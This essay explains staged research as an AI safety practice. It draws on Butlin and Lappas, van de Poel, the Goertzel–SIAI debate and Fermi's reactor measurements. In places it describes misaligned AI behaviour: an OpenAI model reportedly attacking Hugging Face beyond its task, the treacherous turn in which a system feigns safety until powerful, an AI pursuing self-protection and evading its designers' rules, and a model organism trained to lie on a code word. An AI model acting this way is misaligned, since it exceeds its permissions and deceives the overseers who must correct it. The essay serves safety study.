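# Staged research as a safety practice for potentially harmful AI: small steps, written records and peer discussion

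## What staged research is and how AI systems are built

Staged research is the practice of developing a risky system in limited steps. Researchers write down what each step showed, discuss it with other researchers, and need approval before taking the next one. Drug trials are similar in that a few volunteers take a new compound before hundreds of patients do. In artificial intelligence, the practice matters most for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, cannot fully predict what a new frontier model will be able to do, and it could cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

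The closest published statement of the idea comes from a narrow field, research into whether an AI system could be conscious. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) ask organisations to move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, follow strict and transparent safety protocols, consult outside experts on whether and how to continue, and share what they learn, within limits. Applied to other AI research, the proposal has four parts: a limited step, a written record, discussion with peers, and a gate, which is a point where named people must approve any further work.

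### The four parts, in one invented experiment

Suppose a team wants to know whether anyone could detect a deceptive trait in a language model. Researchers do build such models, called model organisms, but this example is invented. The team takes a very small model that runs on a single computer with no network connection. They train it to answer geography questions correctly, but to give wrong answers to the same questions when a certain code word is added. Next they test whether a detector, a second program that reads the model's internal activity, can pick out the wrong answers.

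The step is limited because the team has restricted the model's size, its access to other machines and the question under study, and has set an end date for the experiment. These restrictions keep any damage within what the team can contain or undo. They also guard against what AI safety researchers call an overhang, which is capability that an existing system already makes possible but that nobody has yet drawn out. Butlin and Lappas borrow the concept to argue that an organisation should understand its existing systems before it builds new ones.

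Before training starts, the team writes down what they expect and which result would make them stop. Afterwards they write down what happened, including failed runs. For example, a detector might catch 94 of 100 false answers in English but only 11 of 100 in French. Without a record, people will remember the English result and forget the French one. A record also means the next team doesn't have to repeat a risky experiment to learn what somebody already knew.

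Then they show the write-up to colleagues, and one of them asks whether the detector has found deception or only the code word. She suggests training a second model that sees the same code word and answers truthfully. If the detector flags that model too, the 94 means very little. Nobody on the team had thought of this, and discussion is meant to catch this kind of error, which everyone close to the work shares. Butlin and Lappas want outside experts for the same reason, since their biases and concerns differ from those inside the organisation. Discussion doesn't require publication. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside evaluators included access to technical documents and conversations with the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

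The last step is the gate, a review that must be able to end in a refusal. Three named people, one of them from outside the project, read the record and the objection. They can approve a larger model, send the team back, or end the work. Here they send the team back to train the truthful control model. The gate prevents anyone from training a larger model just because computers are available.

### Three kinds of harm

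"Potentially harmful" covers at least three different things, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about another.

Misuse means that a person uses the system, or the knowledge gained from building it, to hurt others. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The invented team's tiny model could hardly help anyone do anything, but its training recipe might, because a reader could use it to produce a model that lies on cue.

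An AI system acts without authorisation when it does something that neither its developer nor its user permitted, such as entering a computer outside the experiment while working on a task. This can happen even when the user means no harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for the extreme case in which a system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Its experts drew on evidence published before December 2025 and judged that the systems of that time were not capable of this. Less extreme cases have occurred since, including one in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while attempting a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

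The system itself might also suffer, if it were sentient. Butlin and Lappas use "sentience" to mean the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. They see little reason to believe that any existing AI system is conscious, and they note that theorists disagree deeply about whether ordinary computers could support consciousness at all. They still think conscious AI is a realistic enough possibility to plan for. Developers could make a very large number of copies of a sentient program, and a company trying to improve performance might build one by accident. They cite the Perceiver, a network design, as a hint of how that could happen. Its designers did not set out to build a "global workspace", a structure that a prominent theory ties to consciousness, but the design turned out to contain some elements of one.

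### Dual-use research and containment

The deception experiment is dual-use research, meaning that its results can be used for good or harm. A lie detector helps anyone who wants an honest model, but a less scrupulous developer can train a model against it until the lies go undetected. Butlin and Lappas see research on AI consciousness as dual-use in the same way, because findings that would let a careful developer avoid building a conscious system would also let a careless developer build one. OpenAI also applies the term to capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which revises the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, lists the dual-use categories as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve AI.

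A written record of dual-use research can itself be dangerous, because spreading some true information can cause harm. Philosophers call this risk an information hazard. Butlin and Lappas therefore advise organisations to publish as much as they can but to share the most sensitive technical details only with vetted experts and authorities. The invented team could keep a full record inside the laboratory and publish a version without those details.

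Containment uses physical, biological or software barriers to keep an experiment from affecting the outside world. A sealed laboratory contains a virus, and the missing network connection contains the small model. A frontier model needs many machines that constantly exchange data, so its developer has to build the barrier out of software. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three nested barriers: sandboxes, which restrict what the model may do; virtual machines, which separate its work from the underlying computer; and a network perimeter, which cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors the models' behaviour, because it concluded from the Hugging Face attack that sandboxing alone is not enough.

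Containment addresses unauthorised action by an AI system, and it helps against misuse if it also keeps thieves out. It does not protect an AI that suffers while contained. The relevant limits for that harm are on how many copies run, for how long and for what purpose. Butlin and Lappas include these among the measures they propose.

### How a frontier model comes into being

A developer starts by collecting data, mostly from the internet, and cleaning it. The developer can already remove material that contains dangerous knowledge at this stage. In the next stage, pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable connections. An automatic procedure changes these connections slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,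 pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a broad range of information but needs further work to become a useful assistant.

Much of that work is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so the developer can run enormous numbers of attempts without human judges. RL is part of post-training, and the Report finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone. A developer that tracked only the size of its pretraining runs would therefore miss much of the growth in capability.

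Evaluation means testing what the model can do, how it behaves and whether the safeguards around it work. It is hard to list as a separate phase because developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, finds that the policies schedule tests during training and before and after deployment.

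Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff use the model for practical work, before or without a public release. This step is cautious in one respect, since the users are few and known to the company. But the model also gains a great deal of access, and the risk rises with it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI employees can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Outsiders also know less about this phase than about public products.

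To release the model publicly, the developer combines it with filters, tools and an interface, and offers it to customers. Most frontier developers keep the model on their own servers. Some publish its weights, the numerical values of its connections, so that anyone can download and run it.

Developers go through these phases for engineering reasons, and would do so even if they had no interest in safety. A boundary between phases becomes a boundary between stages of research only when someone requires a check before work can continue. OpenAI now says that it divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next.

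### Where a developer can stop

The earliest point at which a developer can pause is before pretraining, when there is no new model to guard. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if its safety work had not advanced enough by then. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said no particular incident prompted the decision.

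A developer can also stop between pretraining and RL, or in the middle of an RL run, and keep a saved copy of the model. In August 2026 OpenAI paused RL aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned frontier run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Stopping a run already under way requires some tools. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, IT之家 reports, and in September the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

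After training a model, the developer can bar its own staff from using it. OpenAI did something close to this on 7 August 2026, when it paused internal work on a model named Astra until that work met stricter security controls. The developer can also use the model internally without releasing it, as OpenAI has done with a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. After release, a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

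The stops a developer's rules require depend on how dangerous the developer considers the model. OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development too, even if no one plans to deploy it. Amodei wants the law to cover development as well. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposal would require companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would let regulators block training and internal use as well as release.

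### What staged research is not

Staged research is most often confused with staged release, in which a developer finishes a system and then publishes it in parts, or to widening groups of users, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. The precautions in a staged release begin only after the system is built. If the invented team trained the largest deceptive model it could afford and then showed it to ten trusted laboratories before anyone else, that would be a staged release without staged research.

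Iterative deployment means releasing successive systems to the public to learn from their use. OpenAI (2025) names it as one of the foundations of its Preparedness Framework. In staged research, researchers also work in steps and learn from each one, but they study systems in a contained laboratory instead of exposing the public to them. A company can do both, using its laboratory results to decide which systems to release.

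A moratorium stops a whole line of work, for everyone, for a set period or until some condition holds. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium on AI consciousness research in 2021. A gate may also stop work, possibly for good, but it stops a single project because of that project's results. Since September 2026, Amodei has urged a policy of pacing, by which he means slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable. Because pacing concerns the speed of work and staging concerns its order, a company could slow down without setting up any gates, or pass through its gates quickly.

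Requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before they build it is stricter than staged research, which gets much of its evidence from building smaller or weaker versions. A safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, falls between the two. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier RL run continues, but treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed that firms demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. This requirement would be demanding, but it would still let developers build up to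 the threshold first.

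## The argument for proceeding in small steps

Staged research is slower and more expensive than building a system in one go, so its supporters owe a reason for the expense. Their case depends on five premises:

1. Researchers can make the steps small enough, and space them widely enough, for warnings to arrive in time.
2. Whatever goes wrong at an early stage does only limited harm.
3. The way a system behaves at one stage is evidence about the next.
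4. Records and discussion correct the researchers' errors without spreading dangerous knowledge.
5. The people in charge stop when the evidence calls for it.

If all five are true, a team that builds a risky system in small steps will probably discover its dangers while they are still small, and will act on what it finds. That makes small steps safer than large ones, but it doesn't make building the system safer than not building it. To defend the research against a moratorium, supporters must also argue that the knowledge is worth the remaining risk, or that somebody else will build the system anyway.

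### What goes wrong without each premise

Suppose that, on some scale of capability, a family of models shows the first signs of trouble at 80 and can do serious damage at 100. A team that moves up from 60 in steps of ten can see the signs at 80 and stop, while a team that jumps from 60 to 110 gets no warning until its model can already do serious damage. The time between steps matters as much as their size. If the signs take two months to appear and the first team moves up every three weeks, it will reach 100 before anyone notices them. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor could stop and measure after each addition, and supporters of staging assume that AI developers can do something similar.

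Early harm has to be limited because otherwise the first experiment may be a disaster. The first engineered virus in a series could start an epidemic, for example. Containment usually limits the harm, but it doesn't work for every kind. If it is wrong to make a sentient program suffer, it is wrong the first time, however small and well isolated the program is.

Small steps can backfire when the results of one stage don't help the team predict the next. Each stage that passes without incident makes reviewers more willing to approve a bigger one, and they may end up less cautious than if the team had run no tests. Earlier results may not carry over because a larger model has abilities that the smaller one lacked, or because a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop pretending, which AI safety researchers call the treacherous turn.

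Records and discussion can fail in two ways. Discussion won't catch an error if everyone taking part has the same blind spot. And if the write-up is an information hazard, a careless developer can rely on the careful team for the hard part of the dangerous work and skip the precautions.

If the people in charge won't stop, the team will go ahead even after learning what is about to go wrong. Writing down a threshold for stopping beforehand helps, but whoever wrote it can usually change it.

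A team can sometimes make up for a weak premise by strengthening another. If one stage is a poor guide to the next, the team can take smaller steps, which leave less room for error in each prediction. If early harm might be large, it can build better containment. But there is no obvious way to make up for reviewers who approve every step.

### The older argument about technology and reform

Most of this reasoning is older than modern AI. Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) traces it through several thinkers who asked how a society should change things it doesn't fully understand.

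The argument starts from the control dilemma, which David Collingridge formulated in 1980. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but people don't yet know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it may be so entrenched that they can no longer undo the damage. Staged research is meant to provide some of that knowledge while the technology is still easy to change.

One response to the dilemma is to predict better. Van de Poel thinks this is worthwhile but doubts it can remove all surprises. He adds that prediction tends to drift towards thrilling and unlikely scenarios. His example is "grey goo", the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 description of tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed all the matter on the planet. Drexler later agreed that this was improbable and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

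The other response is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. Karl Popper described an early version in 1945, which he called "piecemeal social engineering". He wanted reformers to try a measure in a limited part of society and learn from its failures, instead of remaking everything at once. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that planners have little choice but to muddle through in limited steps, because too much is unknown and they can't process enough information to work out a comprehensive scheme. Collingridge returned to the subject in 1992 and blamed several costly technical failures on a lack of trial-and-error learning and flexibility.

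In 1988, Aaron Wildavsky argued that attempts to foresee and prevent risks often weaken a society's resilience, meaning its ability to cope with dangers that nobody foresaw. For AI, this suggests putting some effort into recovery as well as testing, for instance by keeping saved copies and having ways to shut a system down.

All four thinkers assume that somebody will be left to learn from the error. A city can repeal a bad housing policy, but a large enough mistake with an AI system might leave no chance of a second trial, and resilience would not help. The case for incrementalism is therefore strongest where harm is small or repairable. This again means that the argument depends on early harm being limited, which it cannot itself establish.

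Any practical pause between steps would also be too short to reveal harms that take a very long time to appear. Van de Poel notes that engineers have more than fifty years' experience of running nuclear power stations, but that fifty years is very little experience of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

### Van de Poel's conditions

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with its operation to judge its benefits and risks from that experience. Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in computer, was experimental in this sense, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. He considers introducing such a technology an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one, and asks what would make the experiment acceptable.

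Medicine already has rules for experiments on people, so he went through three codes, the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American regulations known as the Common Rule. He sorted their articles under the main principles of bioethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. Then he adapted the rules to technology and arrived at sixteen conditions. Ten of them bear on staging:

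- The experimenters have no other reasonable way left to learn about the risks and benefits.
- Somebody monitors the data and the risks, with attention to privacy.
- It is possible to change or stop the experiment, and those responsible are willing to do so.
- They contain the risks as far as they reasonably can.
- They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more.
- They keep the set-up flexible and avoid locking society into the technology.
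- They avoid experiments that undermine resilience.
- Everyone knows who is responsible for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, changing and stopping the experiment.
- Democratically legitimate bodies approve it.
- Any harm is reversible or, where that is impossible, the victims receive compensation.

The remaining six cover the expected benefits, the rights of the people affected and the fair sharing of risks.

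The condition about stopping requires both the ability and the willingness to stop, and an AI developer could have one without the other. A company may be able to shut a system down easily but have strong commercial reasons not to. Deliberate scaling comes from Popper, flexibility from Collingridge and resilience from Wildavsky. The requirement to be willing to stop comes from the medical codes, with versions in both the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki.

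Van de Poel proposes approval by a democratic body in place of informed consent, the medical rule that two earlier writers on engineering ethics, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, had wanted to apply to new technology. He objects that nobody can identify everyone whom a new technology might affect, and that asking them all would let any one person veto a benefit to the rest. The information they would need may not exist yet either. Collective approval avoids these problems, but it is a far more demanding test than most AI developers have set themselves. In the invented experiment with the deceptive model, three people decided whether the work could proceed, and only one came from outside the project. That may be enough for a tiny model on a disconnected computer, but by van de Poel's reasoning it would not be enough for a system that could harm people who had never heard of it.

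He writes about introducing technology into society after laboratory and field tests have done what they can, so his conditions don't transfer neatly to work inside a laboratory. Some are easier to apply there. He worries that a social experiment has no identifiable experimenter, but an AI company plainly is one and can say who is responsible for what. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that work inside an AI company can affect outsiders who never agreed to take part.

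Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to revise the set as they gain experience. This flexibility is sensible for a framework that covers both sunscreen and nuclear power, but it also makes it easy for a developer in a hurry to find a reason to override a condition.

### Goertzel's case for building early systems

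In October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can. He proposed in a blog post that researchers build and study early AGI systems, and that humanity choose its next steps only after seeing the results. The post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, argued against the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit devoted to the risks of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

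Goertzel had in mind his own OpenCog design, which was about half implemented when he discussed it in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. Their exchange was published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Goertzel expected the finished program to be a kind of childlike savant, which people would have to teach about the world, humanity and itself, much as parents and teachers teach children. The researchers would raise the system in stages, starting with goals that looked benevolent and a design roughly like the human mind, and would learn from the young system whether they had got these right.

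The "Scary Idea" was Goertzel's name for the view that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of "Friendliness" is almost certain to kill all humans. Friendliness was the institute's term for benevolent motives that stay stable while an AI rewrites itself. Goertzel worded the Scary Idea himself, based on conversations and his memory of a guest lecture that the institute's Anna Salamon gave to his students in 2010. Muehlhauser confirmed that people at the institute commonly held the view, but he conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

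### The institute's case for theory first

The institute had published a milder claim. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that a broad range of designs could lead to human extinction, which is weaker than saying that every design lacking a theory almost certainly would. They reasoned that an AI pursuing almost any goal could use the energy and materials that humans need to live, so it could be lethal without hating anyone. If it foresaw that people would destroy an unsafe system, it would have a reason to imitate a safe one until it was powerful. Early tests would then have good results even though the system was unsafe.

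They also doubted that there would be time to react. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement helps to produce the next, which could lead to what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that returns may diminish because researchers find the easy improvements first, but they still thought rapid progress was likely. They expected software to be the bottleneck, so by the time someone solved it, there might be more than enough computers to run many fast copies of the AI. The first AI with human-like research ability might then reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures.

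These two arguments challenge the premises that warnings arrive in time and that behaviour at one stage is evidence about the next. If both are right, the good behaviour of Goertzel's childlike program is no evidence of how it will behave later, and by the time it misbehaves nobody can correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had already warned in a draft book chapter that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too soon that they understand it (Yudkowsky 2006). A few years of pleasant experience with a childlike program seem likely to encourage that mistake.

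The institute therefore wanted the theory to be developed before the system was built. According to a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, Yudkowsky holds that designers should from the start build in the desire not to harm humans.

Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, which is narrower than proof that it is harmless. They accepted that nobody can guarantee what happens when an AI acts in the world. Their example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Inspecting the program could not establish that it would win, but might reveal that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. The guarantee had to be strong because a self-improving AI might make a million successive changes to its own code, and a single bad change could be catastrophic.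 If a tactic fails, by contrast, the AI can try again.

Goertzel could have quoted two passages from the 2010 paper in support of his position. The paper predicted that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI came closer. It also proposed that theorists begin with simple mathematical models of self-modifying programs and extend them incrementally to less idealised cases. Both sides therefore favoured small steps of some kind, but they disagreed about whether to take them in theory or in working systems. The institute did not call for a ban. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that the benefits of AI and the competitive advantages it offered would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce.

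### What the two sides couldn't settle

Goertzel's main complaint was that some of the institute's core positions seemed almost certainly wrong, and that it had not written up a clear argument for them that he could dispute. He thought the reasons he did hear were irrelevant. He recalled that when he asked Salamon for hers, she replied that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He had a point, but showing that a carefully raised AGI isn't a random mind doesn't establish how much the care reduces the danger, and he had no working AGI from which to find out.

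They also disagreed about whether intelligent systems tend towards the same dangerous sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and protecting themselves. Goertzel thought this would hold if many separate AIs were competing to survive, as in evolution, but he doubted that the future would look like that. Muehlhauser answered that competition wasn't necessary. He argued that any system that makes plans will look for whatever helps them, and that a superhuman one would invent a way around any rule its designers had added to hold it back.

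Near the end of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Goertzel acknowledged how little either side could demonstrate. He said the institute's arguments supported the claim that a superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone, but its members believed something much stronger. His own arguments supported the claim that OpenCog might turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, and he too believed something stronger. He added that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping other people's work takes either an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. This is a fair description of how things usually go, but it is a weak justification, because the institute's complaint was that an AGI project could endanger everyone, not only the people who chose to try it.

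The argument depends heavily on how fast AI advances. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a later post about the institute's strategy, raises the possibility of an extended "soft takeoff", in which AI would advance slowly enough for researchers to test safety ideas on early systems, or even have those systems help with the research. Its author associates this approach with Goertzel. A sudden takeoff would leave no time for such testing or help.

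The demand for theory first has changed since then. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI, says that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. A proof concerns a mathematical description of the world, and that description may be wrong. This is already true of proofs about what a program can do to a computer's memory. So supporters of staged research can't dismiss these critics by pointing out that nobody will ever prove an AI safe. The critics agree, and their doubts about late warnings and misleading tests don't depend on a proof being available.

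### Five principles for research on conscious AI

Butlin and Lappas apply the incremental approach to a case in which the AI itself may be harmed. They propose five principles and want organisations to adopt them voluntarily and publicly, including organisations that build the most advanced systems but have no interest in consciousness. Conscium, a London company with which Lappas is affiliated, funded Butlin's part of the work.

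The first principle, on objectives, prioritises research on preventing the mistreatment of conscious AI and on the benefits and risks of AI consciousness. The second, on development, allows an organisation to try to build a conscious system only if doing so contributes significantly to those objectives and effective safeguards minimise the suffering the system might experience or cause. The third sets out the phased approach. The fourth requires organisations to share knowledge, except where it would help irresponsible actors to build conscious systems that they might mistreat. The last is that public statements should be neither overconfident nor misleading. A company breaks this principle by promising investors a conscious machine or by training a chatbot to insist that it couldn't possibly be conscious.

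Under the phased approach, developers examine each system for signs of consciousness before and during training, before deployment and again afterwards, when they know more about what it can do. Independent experts audit the process, and for the most important decisions Butlin and Lappas suggest consulting outside experts, the authorities and the public. This is closer to van de Poel's democratic approval than an ordinary company review is, although the organisation still makes the decision. If developers come to believe they have accidentally built a conscious system, they should generally pause work on it and not deploy it.

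Developers have reason to move gradually because a poorly understood system may have an overhang of latent abilities, which a modest change could release all at once. For example, if a model already had most of what consciousness requires, a seemingly minor change such as adding a memory component might produce a being with a far richer inner life than anyone expected. The size of a step therefore depends on what the system could already do as well as on what developers add. For this reason, Butlin and Lappas want developers to ask whether the system needs each new capability.

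Yudkowsky and colleagues had used the same reasoning to reach a gloomier conclusion. The glut of computers they describe is also an overhang, because the capacity sits unused until the right software arrives. A laboratory that works gradually can reduce the overhang in its own models by studying them until few surprises are left, but it can do very little about the world's supply of chips.

Butlin and Lappas borrow from the rules on animal research to decide which experiments to allow. Under those rules, scientists try to replace animals with other subjects, use fewer of them and refine the procedures. An AI laboratory could likewise use simpler systems or run fewer copies. Butlin and Lappas would weigh harms against benefits, but they doubt that anyone can put accurate figures on either, so they give two rough guides instead. Protecting future AI systems is important enough to justify some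 development of possibly conscious ones, and deploying such systems on a large scale is very unlikely to be justified.

### Metzinger's moratorium and the reply to it

Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium would stop this research, for reasons that Butlin and Lappas summarise and partly accept. People could use successful research on AI consciousness to build conscious systems, and they would have a motive to do so if the same knowledge perhaps also helped them build more capable ones. Some of those people will be malicious or negligent. A conscious program would be easy to copy, so a single discovery could lead to suffering on an enormous scale. On this view, even a very careful laboratory adds to the danger, because its findings remain available to people who don't take the same precautions.

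Butlin and Lappas first reply that a moratorium would lose the benefits of the research. If scientists identified something consciousness requires, engineers could leave it out and build useful systems without the moral risk. Better tests could alert developers during training. If researchers learned what causes pleasure or suffering in a given kind of system, developers could design and use it accordingly.

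Second, they argue that conscious systems may arise inadvertently. Companies pursue capability, and the features that improve it may also produce consciousness, as the accidental global workspace in the Perceiver suggests. Halting consciousness research wouldn't prevent this, and would make people less likely to notice it.

The possibility that ordinary AI development may create suffering by accident is a good objection to a moratorium on consciousness research alone. It is a weaker objection to a broader moratorium, which could cover any development that carries this risk. Butlin and Lappas don't consider that option. The possibility of accidents also doesn't show that anyone needs to build conscious systems on purpose. A narrower moratorium could forbid deliberate construction and still permit theoretical work and tests on existing models. Butlin and Lappas would presumably answer that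 substantial progress is likely to require experimental systems, a claim they make without much argument.

The reply also doesn't account for the first victims. In most staged research, an early failure does little harm and the team learns from it. Here an early success may itself be the harm, and the researchers might not recognise it, because present methods give only a rough, qualitative judgement of how likely a system is to be conscious. Running few copies for short periods limits the suffering but doesn't make the first stage harmless.

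Dangerous findings might also reach people who ought not to have them. Butlin and Lappas accept that some research, such as work on biological weapons, is too hazardous to conduct. They think that research on AI consciousness is different, partly because organisations could adequately protect the sensitive information. They offer no evidence for that, and Metzinger's argument depends on the opposite assumption.

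They make few claims about the willingness to stop. A company may have strong commercial reasons to ignore signs of consciousness in a product, so they suggest countermeasures such as public commitments, independent auditors who work for several competing firms, and non-executive directors whose job is to enforce the principles. They admit that these may fail where the incentives are strong, and that some organisations won't adopt the principles at all. They therefore expect that laws will probably be needed, either to protect conscious AI systems from mistreatment or to prohibit people from creating or using them. A ban on creating them would achieve much of what Metzinger asked for.

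## How large a step can be and how long to wait after it

The case for staged research assumes that researchers can take steps small enough and far enough apart for warnings to reach them in time. This approach worked in Chicago in the autumn of 1942, when Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first nuclear reactor, which they called a pile because it was a heap of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside.

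### Fifty-seven layers

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. In a small pile, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A larger pile loses a smaller share of them. At the critical size, each generation of neutrons produces another just as large, so the reaction sustains itself. Above that size, the reaction grows.

Physicists built the first critical pile under the stands of a sports field in a large city. Before that, they tested thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction, as Fermi recalled in *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, and used the results to plan the full-sized one. They built it in layers about four inches thick, taking measurements all the way up. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), Fermi describes how they left a piece of indium foil near the centre every night. Neutrons make indium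 radioactive, so they measured the foil's activity the next morning to find out how intense the reaction had become.

| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 19 | 78 | 320 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The activity climbs slowly and then shoots up, so it is easier to predict where the climb will end from the last column than from the middle one. If the materials had been only just good enough to sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile, activity would have grown with the square of the radius and the last column would have stayed constant. Instead, the last column fell and was on course to reach zero at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped after laying the 57th.

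The pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the bomb project. Experiments with small piles had led the physicists to slightly underestimate how well the materials would work. A team that trusted those results and built the whole sphere without measuring would have gone well past the critical size. The builders could use the early experiments for planning, but they had to take measurements on the pile itself to know when to stop.

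### Why the inverse falls to zero

Reactor operators still use a simpler version of this method. Suppose a source emits 100 neutrons and each neutron produces, on average, *k* neutrons in the next generation. If *k* is 0.5, the original 100 lead to 50 more, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, for a total of 200. The source has been multiplied by two. In general, the multiplication *M* is

*M* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

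This gives 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. At *k* = 1, the critical point, the sum has no limit, so operators can't read that point off a graph of *M*. But the inverse, 1/*M*, equals 1 − *k*, which falls to zero there. The US Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) explains that operators can find 1/*M* without knowing the strength of the source, by dividing the starting count by the current count.

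For example, suppose a team adds fuel in equal amounts and counts 100, 125, 167, 250 and 500 neutrons per second. Dividing 100 by each count gives 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The next equal addition will bring the figure to zero, so the team should add less than that or stop. The counts alone are less helpful because they rose by 25, 42, 83 and then 250, and someone who saw only the first three increases might think there was plenty of room left.

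Real readings don't always lie on a straight line. The DOE handbook has an exercise in which operators gradually withdraw control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. The count starts at 50 per second and is 55 when the rods are two inches out. A line through the inverses of those two counts reaches zero at 22 inches. At four inches the count is 67, and from then on every new pair of readings gives an estimate of a little over 13 inches. An operator who believed the first estimate and pulled the rods out to 20 inches would have a serious accident.

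In Chicago the early estimates were wrong in the other direction. A line through the readings at 29 and 36 layers reaches zero near layer 49, well before the true figure, and would have made the builders cautious too soon. In both cases the remedy is to take another reading and redraw the line.

### Waiting for the count to settle

After each change, the neutron count takes time to reach its new level. According to DOE, this usually takes one or two minutes, but it takes longer as the reactor approaches criticality. If operators take a reading while the count is still climbing, it will be too low, so they will calculate too high a value for 1/*M* and think the reactor is further from criticality than it is. Operators who rush are most likely to make this error near criticality, where the count takes longest to settle and the safety margin is smallest.

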